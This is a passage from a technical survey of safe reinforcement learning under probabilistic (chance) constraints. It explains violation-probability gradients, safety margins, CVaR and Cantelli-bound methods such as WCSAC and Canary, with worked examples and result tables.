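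| Task | No constraint: return / failures | Indicator-cost constraint: return / failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (PPO) | −341 / 23% | −274 / 0% |
| Cart-pole swing-up (PPO) | −625 / 8% | −557 / 0% |
| Underwater vehicle (TD3) | −539 / 0% | −577 / 0% |

The method evidently works with a binary cost, although the pendulum policy from the middle of training still failed in 30% of trials. These tasks are easier than avoiding rare collisions because the reward and the constraint mostly favor the same behavior: a controller that gets the pendulum upright also earns more reward. Failures are also common early in training, so the algorithm has many to learn from.

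### The gradient of the violation probability

Z is a step function of the cost. It jumps from 0 to 1 at the budget and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero or undefined. Policy-gradient methods avoid differentiating it by changing the probabilities of episodes instead. Write τ for an episode, θ for the policy's parameters and μ for the distribution of starting states. The probability of the episode is

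$$p_\theta(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

and the violation probability is the sum of p over all episodes that contain a violation:

$$v(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,Z(\tau).$$

(With continuous states the sum is an integral.) Whether a given episode counts as a violation doesn't depend on θ, so only p has a gradient. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

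$$\nabla v = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,Z(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which the starting distribution and the transition probabilities don't involve θ and drop out. This leaves

$$\nabla v = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,Z\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The controller can estimate this from its own episodes without a model of the process. As a check, suppose the policy takes a short cut with probability p and a safe detour otherwise, and the short cut ends in a crash 2% of the time. Then v = 0.02p, and its derivative with respect to p is 0.02. Only crashes count in the formula. They occur with probability 0.02p, and each contributes the derivative of log p, which is 1/p, so the average is also 0.02.

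The REINFORCE algorithm gives this formula for an episode with a single reward of 1 or 0. In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) derive it for the safe-set constraint with a longer, step-by-step analysis of the episode. To their knowledge, it was the first explicit gradient for such a constraint. Earlier work had replaced the probability with a bound or approximated its gradient.

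### Two ways to estimate it

Chen and colleagues work with the probability of staying safe, 1 − v. Let G be 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise. Their first estimator, SPG-REINFORCE, is

$$G\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Each safe episode raises the probability of every action in it, while unsafe episodes contribute nothing to the estimate. If the robot avoids hazards for the first 800 steps of a 1,000-step episode and then hits one, the estimator discards all 1,000 actions, including the 800 that kept it safe. At the start of training, almost every episode may be unsafe, in which case the estimator has almost no usable data.

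The gradient estimate is noisy once most episodes are safe. With a 1% violation probability, 99 episodes in 100 have a weight of 1, and their contributions mostly cancel. Subtracting 1 from every weight leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the sum of the log-probability gradients averages zero. Only the unsafe episodes then contribute, and the variance falls by a factor of about 99 if that sum is typically as large in safe episodes as in unsafe ones. Ordinary policy-gradient software gets a similar benefit by subtracting a critic's prediction.

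The second estimator, SPG-Actor-Critic, replaces the final outcome with a prediction:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G^{c}_t\;\Pr(\text{safe from } t+1 \text{ to the end}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here G^c_t is 1 if the episode has been safe up to and including step t, and a critic estimates the probability. In the episode with a violation after 800 steps, the earlier actions now count, each weighted by the probability, at that step, of staying safe. Actions after the violation still have no weight, because the episode can no longer be safe.

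The variance falls because a probability varies less than the outcome it predicts. Suppose that half the robot's actions guarantee a safe finish and the other half give a 98% chance of one. The outcome is 1 (safe) with probability 0.99, so its variance is 0.0099. The prediction is either 1.00 or 0.98, so its variance is 0.0001. The remaining 0.0098 comes from luck after the action and carries no information about the action.

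Chen and colleagues prove the reduction only for the sum of the weights, without the log-probability gradients that multiply them. They call the reduction with those gradients included an intuition. The same reasoning does prove it for any single time step, since the gradient factor is fixed once the state and action are known. The sum over steps is harder because the terms are correlated. The argument also assumes that the critic's probabilities are correct, but a learned critic's errors will bias the gradient. PPO-Lag with an indicator cost makes the same tradeoff, since its cost critic also predicts the chance of a violation.

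### Why the policy may need to know its remaining budget

A critic can predict the chance of a violation only if its input contains everything that chance depends on. For a limit on total cost, this includes the cost so far, which is why Lu and Yi augment the state.

With the remaining budget, b, as an input, the violation probability satisfies a Bellman equation, for b ≥ 0:

$$V(s,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf 1\{c > b\} + \mathbf 1\{c \le b\}\,V(s',\,b-c)\,\big].$$

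If the next step's cost exceeds the remaining budget, the constraint has been violated. Otherwise, the problem continues from the next state with that cost subtracted from the budget. The critic therefore needs the remaining budget as an additional input, and it has to learn to evaluate every state at every budget level, including levels that rarely occur in training.

A safe-set constraint needs only a yes-or-no flag for whether the system has already left the set, or no flag if the episode ends at the first violation. The time left can also matter, because a robot with ten steps to go has fewer chances to fail than one with 900. Malaniya and colleagues therefore add the elapsed fraction of the episode to the observation. They don't add a budget, because their episodes have no running total of harm.

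*Saute RL*, the 2022 method in the driving comparison, uses the remaining budget to impose the stricter requirement that C stay within d almost surely (with probability 1, so ε = 0). The method adds the remaining budget to the state and leaves the reward unchanged until the budget runs out, after which a large penalty replaces the reward at every step. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the policy, with no multiplier to adjust. Because the policy takes the budget as an input, it can run with different budgets.

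In theory the penalty is infinite, but in practice it has to be finite, so Geibel and Wysotzki's objection to fixed penalties applies again. An almost-sure limit may also be impossible to meet. If there is always some chance that a gust of wind will push a drone into a wall, no policy has a violation probability of zero, and the engineer has to choose some ε greater than zero.

### Tossing a coin between two actions

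Even with the right inputs, the best policy under a chance constraint may have to choose its actions randomly. In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) propose a policy that produces two candidate actions and a probability in each state, then tosses a weighted coin to choose between them. They prove that some policy of this form is optimal for the chance-constrained problem.

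Suppose the robot can take one of two routes at a junction, a slow one with a return of 10 and no risk, or a fast one with a return of 20 and a 5% chance of a violation. The violation probability is limited to ε = 2%. A policy that always makes the same choice has to take the slow route. Taking the fast route 40% of the time raises the violation probability to exactly 2% and the average return to 14.

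A compromise action might do as well as randomising. If a medium-speed route had a return of 15 and a 2% risk, the robot should take it. Randomising helps when the compromises are poor, for example when an obstacle between the two routes makes a middle route both slow and dangerous. Mixing two options is enough because there is only one constraint. On a plot of every option's return and risk, mixtures fill in the straight lines between the points, and the best achievable return at a given risk always lies on a point or on a line between two of them.

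The usual policy networks aren't flexible enough to represent a random choice between two candidates, and the joint chance constraint is hard to handle directly in training. Shen and colleagues therefore replace that constraint with an expected cumulative safety constraint and adapt CPO to train both the candidates and the probability of choosing each.

A chance constraint can also leave some people facing a higher risk than its limit, because it averages violations over episodes, just as an expected-cost constraint averages harm. In the junction example, the policy meets a 2% limit, but the people near the fast route on a given day face a 5% chance of a violation.

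### The main difficulty: too few violations to learn from

All of these methods estimate a probability by counting, and at the levels that designers want there is little to count. If v is the violation probability and n the number of episodes, the standard error of the estimate, relative to v itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{n\,v}} .$$

| Violation probability | Violations expected in 1,000 episodes | Relative standard error | Episodes needed for a relative error of 10% |
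|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 14% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 10 | 31% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100% | 99,900 |

With a true violation rate of 1%, a thousand episodes contain only about ten violations, so the estimated rate could easily fall anywhere between 0.4% and 1.6%. The last column gives the number of episodes needed for a single policy, and training changes the policy after every batch. At 1,000 steps each, 9,900 episodes take 9.9 million steps, more than a quarter of a complete training run in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues.

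A batch of 20 episodes, the size they used, can't produce an estimated violation rate between 0 and 5%. With ε = 1% and a step size of η, the multiplier λ falls by 0.01η after each batch without a violation and rises by at least 0.04η after any other. Chen and colleagues update after every episode, so a safe episode lowers λ by 0.01η and an unsafe one raises it by 0.99η. These steps balance on average when exactly 1% of episodes are unsafe, but λ falls slowly over many safe episodes and rises sharply after an unsafe one.

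The gradient is even noisier because each episode yields only a yes or no on whether a violation occurred. As the policy improves, it also produces fewer violations to learn from.

### Separating the integral term

Peng and colleagues obtain more violations by running 4,096 simulated episodes for each policy update, which assumes that the engineer has a model of the process with random disturbances. The share of episodes with a violation gives v̂. To compute the gradient, they replace the indicator with a smooth, steep curve that is close to 1 inside the safe set and close to 0 outside. The product of the curve's values over all time steps is near 1 for a safe episode and near 0 for an unsafe one, and the software can differentiate this product through the model. A steeper curve approximates the true gradient more closely, but only episodes that pass very near the boundary then affect the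 estimate, so precision again requires more episodes.

The multiplier follows Stooke and colleagues' rule without the derivative term, and the overrun is v̂ − ε. Peng and colleagues treat the older penalty method, in which the penalty grows with the current violation, as pure proportional control.

When the limit is a small probability, the integral term recovers slowly from early violations, a problem it does not have with a cost limit of 25. Suppose ε is 0.1% and half the episodes of an untrained policy are unsafe. The running sum of overruns then grows by 0.499 in one iteration. Because v̂ cannot fall below 0, the sum shrinks by only 0.001 per iteration even once the policy is perfectly safe, so it takes 499 iterations to undo that first increase. Until then, λ stays far too high and the controller is more conservative than necessary.

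Integral separation fixes this by not adding to the sum when the overrun is large, so the proportional term handles the early stage alone. In the simulations, an overrun above 20 percentage points added nothing, one between 5 and 20 points counted at 30%, and a smaller one counted in full. Peng and colleagues call the result the separated proportional-integral Lagrangian, or SPIL.

In their 2021 test, a car had to follow another closely while keeping a gap of more than 2 metres throughout a 4-second horizon, with a probability of either 90% or 99.9%. SPIL met both limits. Pure proportional control missed both limits at both strengths tested, and pure integral control roughly met them but oscillated at the 90% limit. Starting from deliberately unsafe policies at the 99.9% limit, the version without separation soon became 100% safe and stayed so, but its return was poor. Training with the model-based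 gradient reached the required safety within about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than with PPO's gradient.

With 4,096 episodes per iteration, a violation probability of 0.1% produces only about four violations, so the estimated probability has a relative standard error of 49%. Violations are easy to count when the required probability of staying safe is 90%, but some controller settings still fell slightly short of it. The average probability of staying safe ranged from 88.2% to 91.6% depending on the settings.

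Peng and colleagues also trained a policy for a real wheeled robot, which had to keep its distance from a moving obstacle over a 10-second horizon with a probability of 99%. The robot avoided the obstacle in five scenarios, including two in which the obstacle behaved aggressively. Five runs are too few to confirm a 99% probability, and the limit applied to a model rather than to the real robot. Peng and colleagues call the model relatively naive and inaccurate, and they set its disturbances from experience instead of measuring them.

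### Tightening the constraint by a margin

A backoff is a safety margin that lets the policy train with almost no reliance on rare violations. If a concentration must stay below 800, for example, the policy might train against a limit of 770 so that ordinary variation seldom carries it past 800. For the robot, this would mean training with hazards drawn larger than they are. The cost grows with the distance past the tightened limit, so nearly every episode is informative, and the engineer counts violations only to choose the size of the margin.

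Petsagkourakis and colleagues automate that choice. They first train a policy without margins and simulate it 1,000 times. For each constraint and time step, the initial margin is the gap between the average and a high percentile of the simulated values. If the concentration averages 800 and exceeds 830 in 1% of runs, a margin of 30 should be about right, provided the spread stays the same when the policy changes. It usually doesn't, so they multiply each constraint's margins by an adjustable factor, retrain, simulate again and count the violations. A larger factor makes the policy safer but reduces return, and too large a factor can leave no feasible policy.

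Because each trial of the factors requires retraining, they choose the next trial by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical curve to the results so far and picks the most promising point. Their examples needed no more than 13 rounds, each starting from the previous policy. They look for the smallest margin at which a statistical lower bound on the probability of staying safe, not just the observed share, reaches the required level.

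Their 2020 case study was a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a blue pigment. The controller sets the light and the inflow of nitrate. It has to keep the nitrate concentration at or below 800 and the phycocyanin at or below 1.1% of the biomass throughout the batch, with a joint probability of 99%. Without backoffs, nearly half the simulated runs broke a limit, in line with the rough 50% figure. With backoffs, the policy met the 99% requirement, and the final product concentration fell by only 2.4%, from 0.167 to 0.163.

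Margins suit this problem because the violations come from modest variation around a planned course. A wider margin would do little to prevent a collision caused by a failed sensor, because the robot would be far from its planned course. The method also needs constraints with a measurable distance to the limit, and a simulator accurate enough for its violation counts to be reliable.

### Counting safe stretches instead of safe episodes

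Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, concede that the exact gradient is so noisy for long episodes and complex dynamics that training sometimes fails. As a compromise between the indicator cost and a count of unsafe steps, they slide a window of N + 1 consecutive steps along the episode and count the positions where it contains any unsafe step. With N = 0, this count is the dense signal of ordinary PPO-Lag, and with a window as long as the episode, it is the indicator cost. By Boole's inequality, if the expected count is at most ε, so is the violation probability.

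Windows longer than one step can count the same violation several times. Suppose that the robot clips a hazard for a single step in the middle of a 1,000-step episode. This breaks one window if windows are one step long or cover the whole episode, but eleven if they are eleven steps long. To keep the expected number of broken windows at 0.01 per episode, the robot could have such an episode only once in 1,100, which is far stricter than the chance constraint requires. The algorithm that Chen and Paternain propose can avoid this extra caution. It uses the windows to reward safe behaviour during the policy update, but it adjusts λ according to whether whole episodes stay safe, so the penalty falls once the true violation probability is below ε.

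## The case for conservative bounds on the tail: CVaR and Cantelli's inequality

An indicator cost records only whether an episode went over budget. An engineer can keep the chance constraint as the goal but train the policy on a safe approximation, a different condition that guarantees the chance constraint whenever it holds. Boole's inequality gives one that counts unsafe steps. The two in this section, a limit on CVaR and a limit on the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, also use the size of the costs. Both are stricter than the chance constraint, so they may lower the return but provide a steadier training signal.

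### Replacing the step with a ramp

Pick a threshold z below d and replace the indicator's jump at d with a ramp that stays at 0 up to z, then rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at d. The height of the ramp is (C − z)⁺ / (d − z), where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The ramp is never below the indicator, so its average is at least the violation probability:

$$\Pr(C>d)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)^+\big]}{d-z}.$$

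The chance constraint therefore holds if the right-hand side is at most ε, which rearranges to

$$z+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)^+\big]\;\le\; d .$$

Any z will do, and the least restrictive choice is the one that makes the left-hand side smallest. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that this smallest value is CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)^+\big]\Big\},$$

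and that VaR is a value of z that attains it. There is also a shorter way to see why a CVaR limit implies the chance constraint. If more than a fraction ε of episodes exceeded d, then every episode in the worst fraction ε would exceed d, and so would their average.

Suppose the robot's cost is 5 in 80% of episodes, 20 in 15% and 60 in 5%, with d = 25 and ε = 10%. The expression in braces is 55 at z = 5, 40 at z = 20 and 45 at z = 30. The minimum is 40, which is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, half at 60 and half at 20. Only 5% of episodes are over budget, so the policy satisfies the chance constraint, but its CVaR of 40 is well above the limit of 25. Under a CVaR limit, as under an expected-cost limit, a policy still does better if a robot that is already over budget gets out of the hazard.

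### CVaR inside the training loop

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, develop algorithms for both kinds of limit. They consider a chance constraint particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and CVaR more informative when the size of a rare loss matters, as in finance. For CVaR they put the formula into a Lagrangian. With return as the objective, it is

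$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,z,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\Big(z+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)^+\big]-d\Big).$$

Training now adjusts the policy, the threshold z and the multiplier λ. The policy update penalises each episode by λ(C − z)⁺/ε. The threshold z rises when more than a fraction ε of episodes exceed it and falls when fewer do, so it settles near VaR. The multiplier λ follows the same rule as in PPO-Lag, with the estimated CVaR in place of the mean cost. An inaccurate z can only make the constraint stricter, because CVaR is the minimum of z + E[(C − z)⁺]/ε over all z.

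The penalty depends on the episode's total cost, so Chow and colleagues include the cost accumulated so far in the state. They prove that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies when there are finitely many states and actions. They tested the algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and an ad recommendation system, neither of which involved continuous control.

Two later methods apply CVaR limits to neural-network policies. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe CPPO as PPO with a Lagrangian that enforces a CVaR constraint, which makes it the closest method to PPO-Lag. CVaR-CPO builds on CPO, and its cost critic predicts the distribution of future costs rather than only their average. In an early comparison, *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) reports that a CVaR version of PPO performed better than PPO-Lag at lower cost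 in both environments tested. However, it set the risk level at 0.5, so the limit covered the worst half of episodes and the result provides little evidence about rare ones.

### WCSAC's Gaussian shortcut

With ε = 2%, only about one episode in fifty has a cost above z, and the formula multiplies the excess by 50. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) avoids relying on so few episodes by assuming that the cost distribution is Gaussian. Its algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic, extends soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience and encourages some randomness in the policy.

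In the motivating example, an agent acts twice per episode and has a cost budget of 1.95. Moving has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while staying put has a reward and cost of zero. A policy that moves 90% of the time has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the budget, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the budget.

WCSAC trains one network to predict the mean of the future cost, Q_C, and another to predict its variance, V_C. The variance has a Bellman equation of its own, so the software can learn both from single steps. For a Gaussian, CVaR is then

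$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon = Q_C+\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)\big)}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{V_C},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At ε = 10% the factor in front of the standard deviation is about 1.75. If the critics predict a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, CVaR is 24, just within a budget of 25. This estimate replaces the predicted mean cost in both the policy update and the multiplier update.

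WCSAC applies its limit at every step to the discounted future cost. A robot that has already incurred 24 of its 25 allowed units of cost therefore faces the same limit as one that has incurred none. This kind of limit does not bound the CVaR of the whole episode's cost.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) justifies using a Gaussian because its algorithm has to compute CVaR for every data point at every update, which is only feasible with a closed formula. A Gaussian puts very little probability on extreme values, but the paper treats this as tolerable because a collision sets a floor on the reward, so losses cannot grow without limit. However, a bounded loss can still be many standard deviations from the mean. The policy with costs of 5, 20 and 60 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 12.6, so its Gaussian CVaR is 32, while the true value is 40. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement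 learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their Gaussian version may underestimate cost. They add a version that learns the quantiles of the cost distribution directly, which behaves more conservatively and controls risk better in complex environments.

Another weakness of WCSAC is that it adjusts the multiplier λ from its critic's estimate of risk, whereas PPO-Lag uses measured costs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small. WCSAC can also be too cautious while exploring. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by adding a separate exploration policy, which seeks out uncertain regions that may be rewarding as long as an optimistic estimate of their CVaR is within the limit.

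### PPO as a black box

CVaR belongs to a family of risk measures called optimized certainty equivalents, all of which have the form "choose the best z, then average a function of the cost and z". Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, exploit this form to leave PPO unchanged. They apply the risk measure to the cost of a single step, drawn at random from the run with earlier steps more likely, instead of to the total cost of an episode. For a fixed z, the CVaR expression is then an average of per-step terms,

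$$z+\frac{1}{\beta}(c_t-z)^+,$$

where β is the fraction of worst steps. PPO can train on the reward minus λ times this term, without any record of the cost so far. An outer loop runs PPO to an approximate solution, collects episodes with the resulting policy, adjusts z and λ by a gradient step, and starts again.

For each fixed z, the problem is an ordinary constrained one with a modified cost, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies and the duality gap is zero. The full method is exact if, for every z in some region around the best one, a policy exists that stays strictly within the limit. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the gap is zero without this extra condition. They note that no comparable result links the Lagrangian of Chow and colleagues to the original constrained problem, and they acknowledge that solving for a policy before each update of z and λ takes a lot of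 computation.

They tested the method on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with the Point robot, adding a little random noise to every action. These are means over the last ten evaluation episodes:

| Task | Unconstrained PPO: return / cost | CVaR-limited PPO: return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 24.3 / 150.8 | 2.6 / 0 |
| Circle | 60.2 / 206.7 | 39.2 / 0 |
| Goal | 21.9 / 45.1 | 13.6 / 0 |
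| Push | 0.9 / 38.5 | 2.4 / 0 |

The policies incurred no cost, with much lower return on Button and higher return on Push. Lee and colleagues add that no other PPO-based method reached zero cost in the published benchmark, but those methods were trained with a limit of 25, which did not require zero cost. Ten episodes without a violation are consistent with a violation probability as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

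A per-step CVaR limit also does not restrict how costs cluster within an episode. When each step costs 0 or 1 and a share q of steps is unsafe, the CVaR of the worst fraction β is q/β, or 1 if q exceeds β. Any limit below 1 therefore limits the average share of unsafe steps, which makes it an expected-cost constraint with a smaller budget. In the speed-limit tasks, the cost is the agent's speed, which varies continuously, so the limit acts on a tail. After training, z matched the corresponding quantile of the agent's speeds over 100 episodes, as the theory predicts.

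### Deriving a limit from Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess avoid both the Gaussian assumption and the reliance on the few worst episodes. Their method, Canary, uses only the mean of the episode cost, m, and its standard deviation, σ. Where CVaR replaces the indicator's step with a ramp, Canary in effect replaces it with a parabola. Suppose m is below d. For any positive w, the curve

$$\left(\frac{C-m+w}{d-m+w}\right)^2$$

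is at least 1 when C is at or above d and is never negative, so its average is at least the violation probability. That average is (σ² + w²) / (d − m + w)², and it is smallest when w = σ² / (d − m). Substituting this value gives Cantelli's inequality:

$$\Pr(C>d)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-m)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most ε when

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\sigma^2\;\le\;(d-m)^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}\;\le\; d .$$

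Canary trains with the squared version and needs a second constraint, m ≤ d. Without it, a policy with a mean of 250 and a small standard deviation would pass with a budget of 150, because squaring removes the sign of d − m.

At ε = 0.02 the square root is exactly 7, so the mean plus seven standard deviations must be within budget. With a budget of 150 and a mean of 100, the standard deviation may be at most 50/7, or about 7.1. If the cost were Gaussian, 2.05 standard deviations would be enough and σ could be as high as 24. The difference grows as ε shrinks:

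| ε | Standard deviations needed: Cantelli | Standard deviations needed: Gaussian | Largest σ for m = 100, d = 150: Cantelli | Largest σ for m = 100, d = 150: Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.28 | 16.7 | 39.0 |
| 2% | 7.0 | 2.05 | 7.1 | 24.3 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 2.33 | 5.0 | 21.5 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.09 | 1.6 | 16.2 |

Cantelli's bound is the tightest that uses only the mean and standard deviation and holds for every distribution. It is exact for a distribution with two values. In the case above, 98% of episodes would cost about 99 and 2% would cost 150. Rare collisions produce a similar pattern, with nearly all episodes alike and a few much worse, so this worst case is plausible. In the example from Tetteh and Fleming, where 10% of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. At ε = 10%, the Cantelli bound is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100, the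 same as CVaR.

The Cantelli bound is at least as high as CVaR, because it equals the highest CVaR of any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. CVaR is in turn at least as high as VaR. Every policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint therefore satisfies the CVaR limit, and every policy that satisfies the CVaR limit satisfies the chance constraint, but neither converse holds. For the policy with costs of 5, 20 and 60 and ε = 10%, VaR is 20, CVaR is 40 and the Cantelli bound is about 48. With a budget of 45, this policy would satisfy the CVaR limit but not the Cantelli constraint.

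Some of this extra strictness serves no safety purpose, because standard deviation also rises when some episodes are unusually safe. Suppose half of a policy's episodes cost nothing and half cost 100. The policy never exceeds a budget of 150, and its CVaR at 2% is 100. But its mean and standard deviation are both 50, so the Cantelli bound is 400. If the harmless episodes cost 100 as well, the bound would fall to 100.

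### Charging for the square of the cost

The mean cost is already a sum of per-step costs, but the variance is E[C²] − m², and C² belongs to the episode as a whole. Tangri and Calliess split it into steps. If y_t is the cost accumulated before step t, then, without discounting,

$$C^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2\,y_t\,c_t\big).$$

For the robot, the first step in a hazard adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5, for a total of 9. The fiftieth step adds 99. A critic can learn to predict these amounts like any other cost, provided that its input includes y_t and, with discounting, the current discount factor. Nearly every step in a hazard now provides information about the spread of the episode's total cost, whether or not the episode exceeds its budget.

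The remaining term, m², is not the average of any per-step cost, because it is the product of two averages. Canary moves it to the other side of the constraint,

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\mathbb{E}[C^2]+2dm\;\le\;\frac{m^2}{\varepsilon}+d^2,$$

and approximates both sides from episodes of the current policy at each update.

The update follows CPO, so no multiplier carries over from one iteration to the next. The algorithm searches only policies within a small distance of the current one and predicts their return, mean cost and Cantelli constraint. If none has a predicted mean cost within budget, it lowers the predicted mean as far as it can, regardless of return. If it can bring the predicted mean within budget but can't meet the Cantelli constraint, it gets as close to that constraint as possible while keeping the predicted mean within budget. It maximises return only when it can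 meet both constraints. Tangri and Calliess bound how far such an update can overshoot the Cantelli constraint, but no update is certain to satisfy the chance constraint.

### How many episodes inform each estimate

The main argument for Canary is statistical. Tangri and Calliess compare methods by relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the quantity it estimates. Let N be the number of episodes in a batch, p the violation probability and f the probability that an episode has any cost at all. The relative variance of both the constraint's value and its gradient is then, up to constant factors:

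| Constraint | Episodes that contribute | Relative variance | Expected number in a batch of 1,000 if p = 1%, ε = 2%, f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator cost | those with C > d | 1/(pN) | 10 |
| CVaR | those with C above VaR | 1/(εN) | 20 |
| Cantelli | those with C > 0 | 1/(fN) | 900 |

As ε shrinks, p has to shrink too, so the indicator and CVaR estimates become noisier. Canary's estimate does not depend on ε. Over 30 training runs in IcyLake, a 4 × 4 grid with icy squares to avoid, Tangri and Calliess found that relative variance grew for the indicator and CVaR methods as ε fell but stayed flat for Canary.

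The result requires dense costs, meaning that f is greater than ε. A robot that brushes against hazards in most episodes easily meets this condition. But if the only cost is a collision and collisions happen in 1% of episodes, f is also 1%, and Canary has no more data to learn from than the other methods. It therefore loses its statistical advantage in the case that most motivates a chance constraint, unless the engineer can also assign a cost to less serious events, such as driving too close to a pedestrian.

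Dense costs are not sufficient either, because the proof also assumes that the costs of different episodes are not too unequal. Specifically, the average of C⁴ must be at most a constant multiple of the squared average of C². Suppose that 99% of episodes cost 10 and 1% cost 900. Every episode has a cost, so f = 1, but nearly all the variance comes from the bad 1%. About four in five batches of 20 episodes will contain no bad episode, and their estimated standard deviation will be 0 when the true one is about 89. With d = 25, the policy would then appear to satisfy the Cantelli constraint by a wide margin. Canary can't detect a kind of accident that never appears in its data, because it infers the risk of a violation from ordinary variation in cost.

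### Whether the bound is too strict

At ε = 2%, the Cantelli constraint requires a margin of seven standard deviations, so a policy that meets the chance constraint and earns a higher return may fail the Cantelli constraint. Some problems have policies that meet the chance constraint but none that meet the Cantelli constraint. Tangri and Calliess found that Canary's violation rates in IcyLake settled at between a quarter and a half of the chosen ε, and they acknowledge that this caution reduces reward.

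Slack under a Cantelli constraint can come from two sources. Inequality slack is the difference between Cantelli's bound and the true violation probability. Optimiser slack arises when training stops well inside the constraint and forgoes return that the constraint would have allowed. Better optimisation could remove optimiser slack but not inequality slack, which is inherent in the bound.

To separate inequality slack from optimiser slack, they checked where training ended up in three environments with ε = 2%. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot that has to run on a limited battery, and PointGoal is their version of the hazard-avoiding robot's task. In these two environments, all 60 runs ended slightly outside the Cantelli constraint, so all the remaining margin was inequality slack. In IcyLake, 22 of 30 runs ended inside the constraint and had optimiser slack as well. Overall, 82 of the 90 runs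 kept the violation probability below 2%.

This finding only partly answers the objection. It shows that the optimiser wasn't needlessly conservative on the two robot tasks, but also that the policies there never satisfied the condition that guarantees the chance constraint. They were mostly safe anyway because the bound is loose, and the evidence for their safety is the measured violation rate rather than Cantelli's inequality.

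A Gaussian assumption would remove most of the slack in Cantelli's inequality, but it badly underestimates the violation probability on the same data. The budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. A Gaussian would put the violation probability at around one in a billion in EcoAnt and one in ten million in PointGoal. The measured rates were roughly 0.2% and 1%, about two million and 30,000 times higher. Cantelli's inequality gives upper bounds of 2.6% and 3.8%, about 13 and 4 times the measured rates.

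The Gaussian assumption is less dangerous closer to the mean. Tetteh and Fleming reimplemented WCSAC for the worst tenth of episodes, with a cost budget of 25 and a fixed penalty weight of 5, and trained it three times on each of four locomotion tasks. In tests of 100 episodes, the CVaR of the actual costs was within budget for every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but not for every run on Hopper and Walker2d. Because the penalty weight was fixed, the runs that stayed within budget may have done so more because the penalty was heavy than because the estimate of the tail was accurate.

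## Whether one kind of limit implies the other

A CVaR limit and the Cantelli constraint both guarantee the chance constraint, but both need more information about the costs than their mean. A limit on the mean alone also guarantees the chance constraint if it is far below the budget, and an engineer can impose it without changing PPO-Lag. Conversely, a chance constraint restricts the mean only loosely, and it can even give the agent an incentive to fail.

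### What a limit on the mean guarantees

The ratio C/d is never negative, and it exceeds 1 whenever an episode goes over budget. It is therefore at least as large as the indicator cost in every episode, and the same holds for their averages. This is Markov's inequality:

$$\Pr(C>d)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{d}.$$

The chance constraint holds whenever E[C] ≤ εd.

If the limit on the mean equals the budget, as in most PPO-Lag experiments, Markov's inequality guarantees nothing, because its bound on the probability of going over budget can be as high as 1. A tighter inequality based only on the mean would not help. For example, a robot that spends 26 steps in hazards in 96% of its episodes and none in the rest has a mean cost of 24.96, so it meets an expected-cost limit of 25 but exceeds a budget of 25 in almost every episode.

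With d = 25 and ε = 2%, the mean cost can be at most 0.5, or an average of one step in a hazard every two episodes of 1,000 steps. The limit rises to 2.5 at ε = 10% and falls to 0.025 at ε = 0.1%, or one step in a hazard every 40 episodes.

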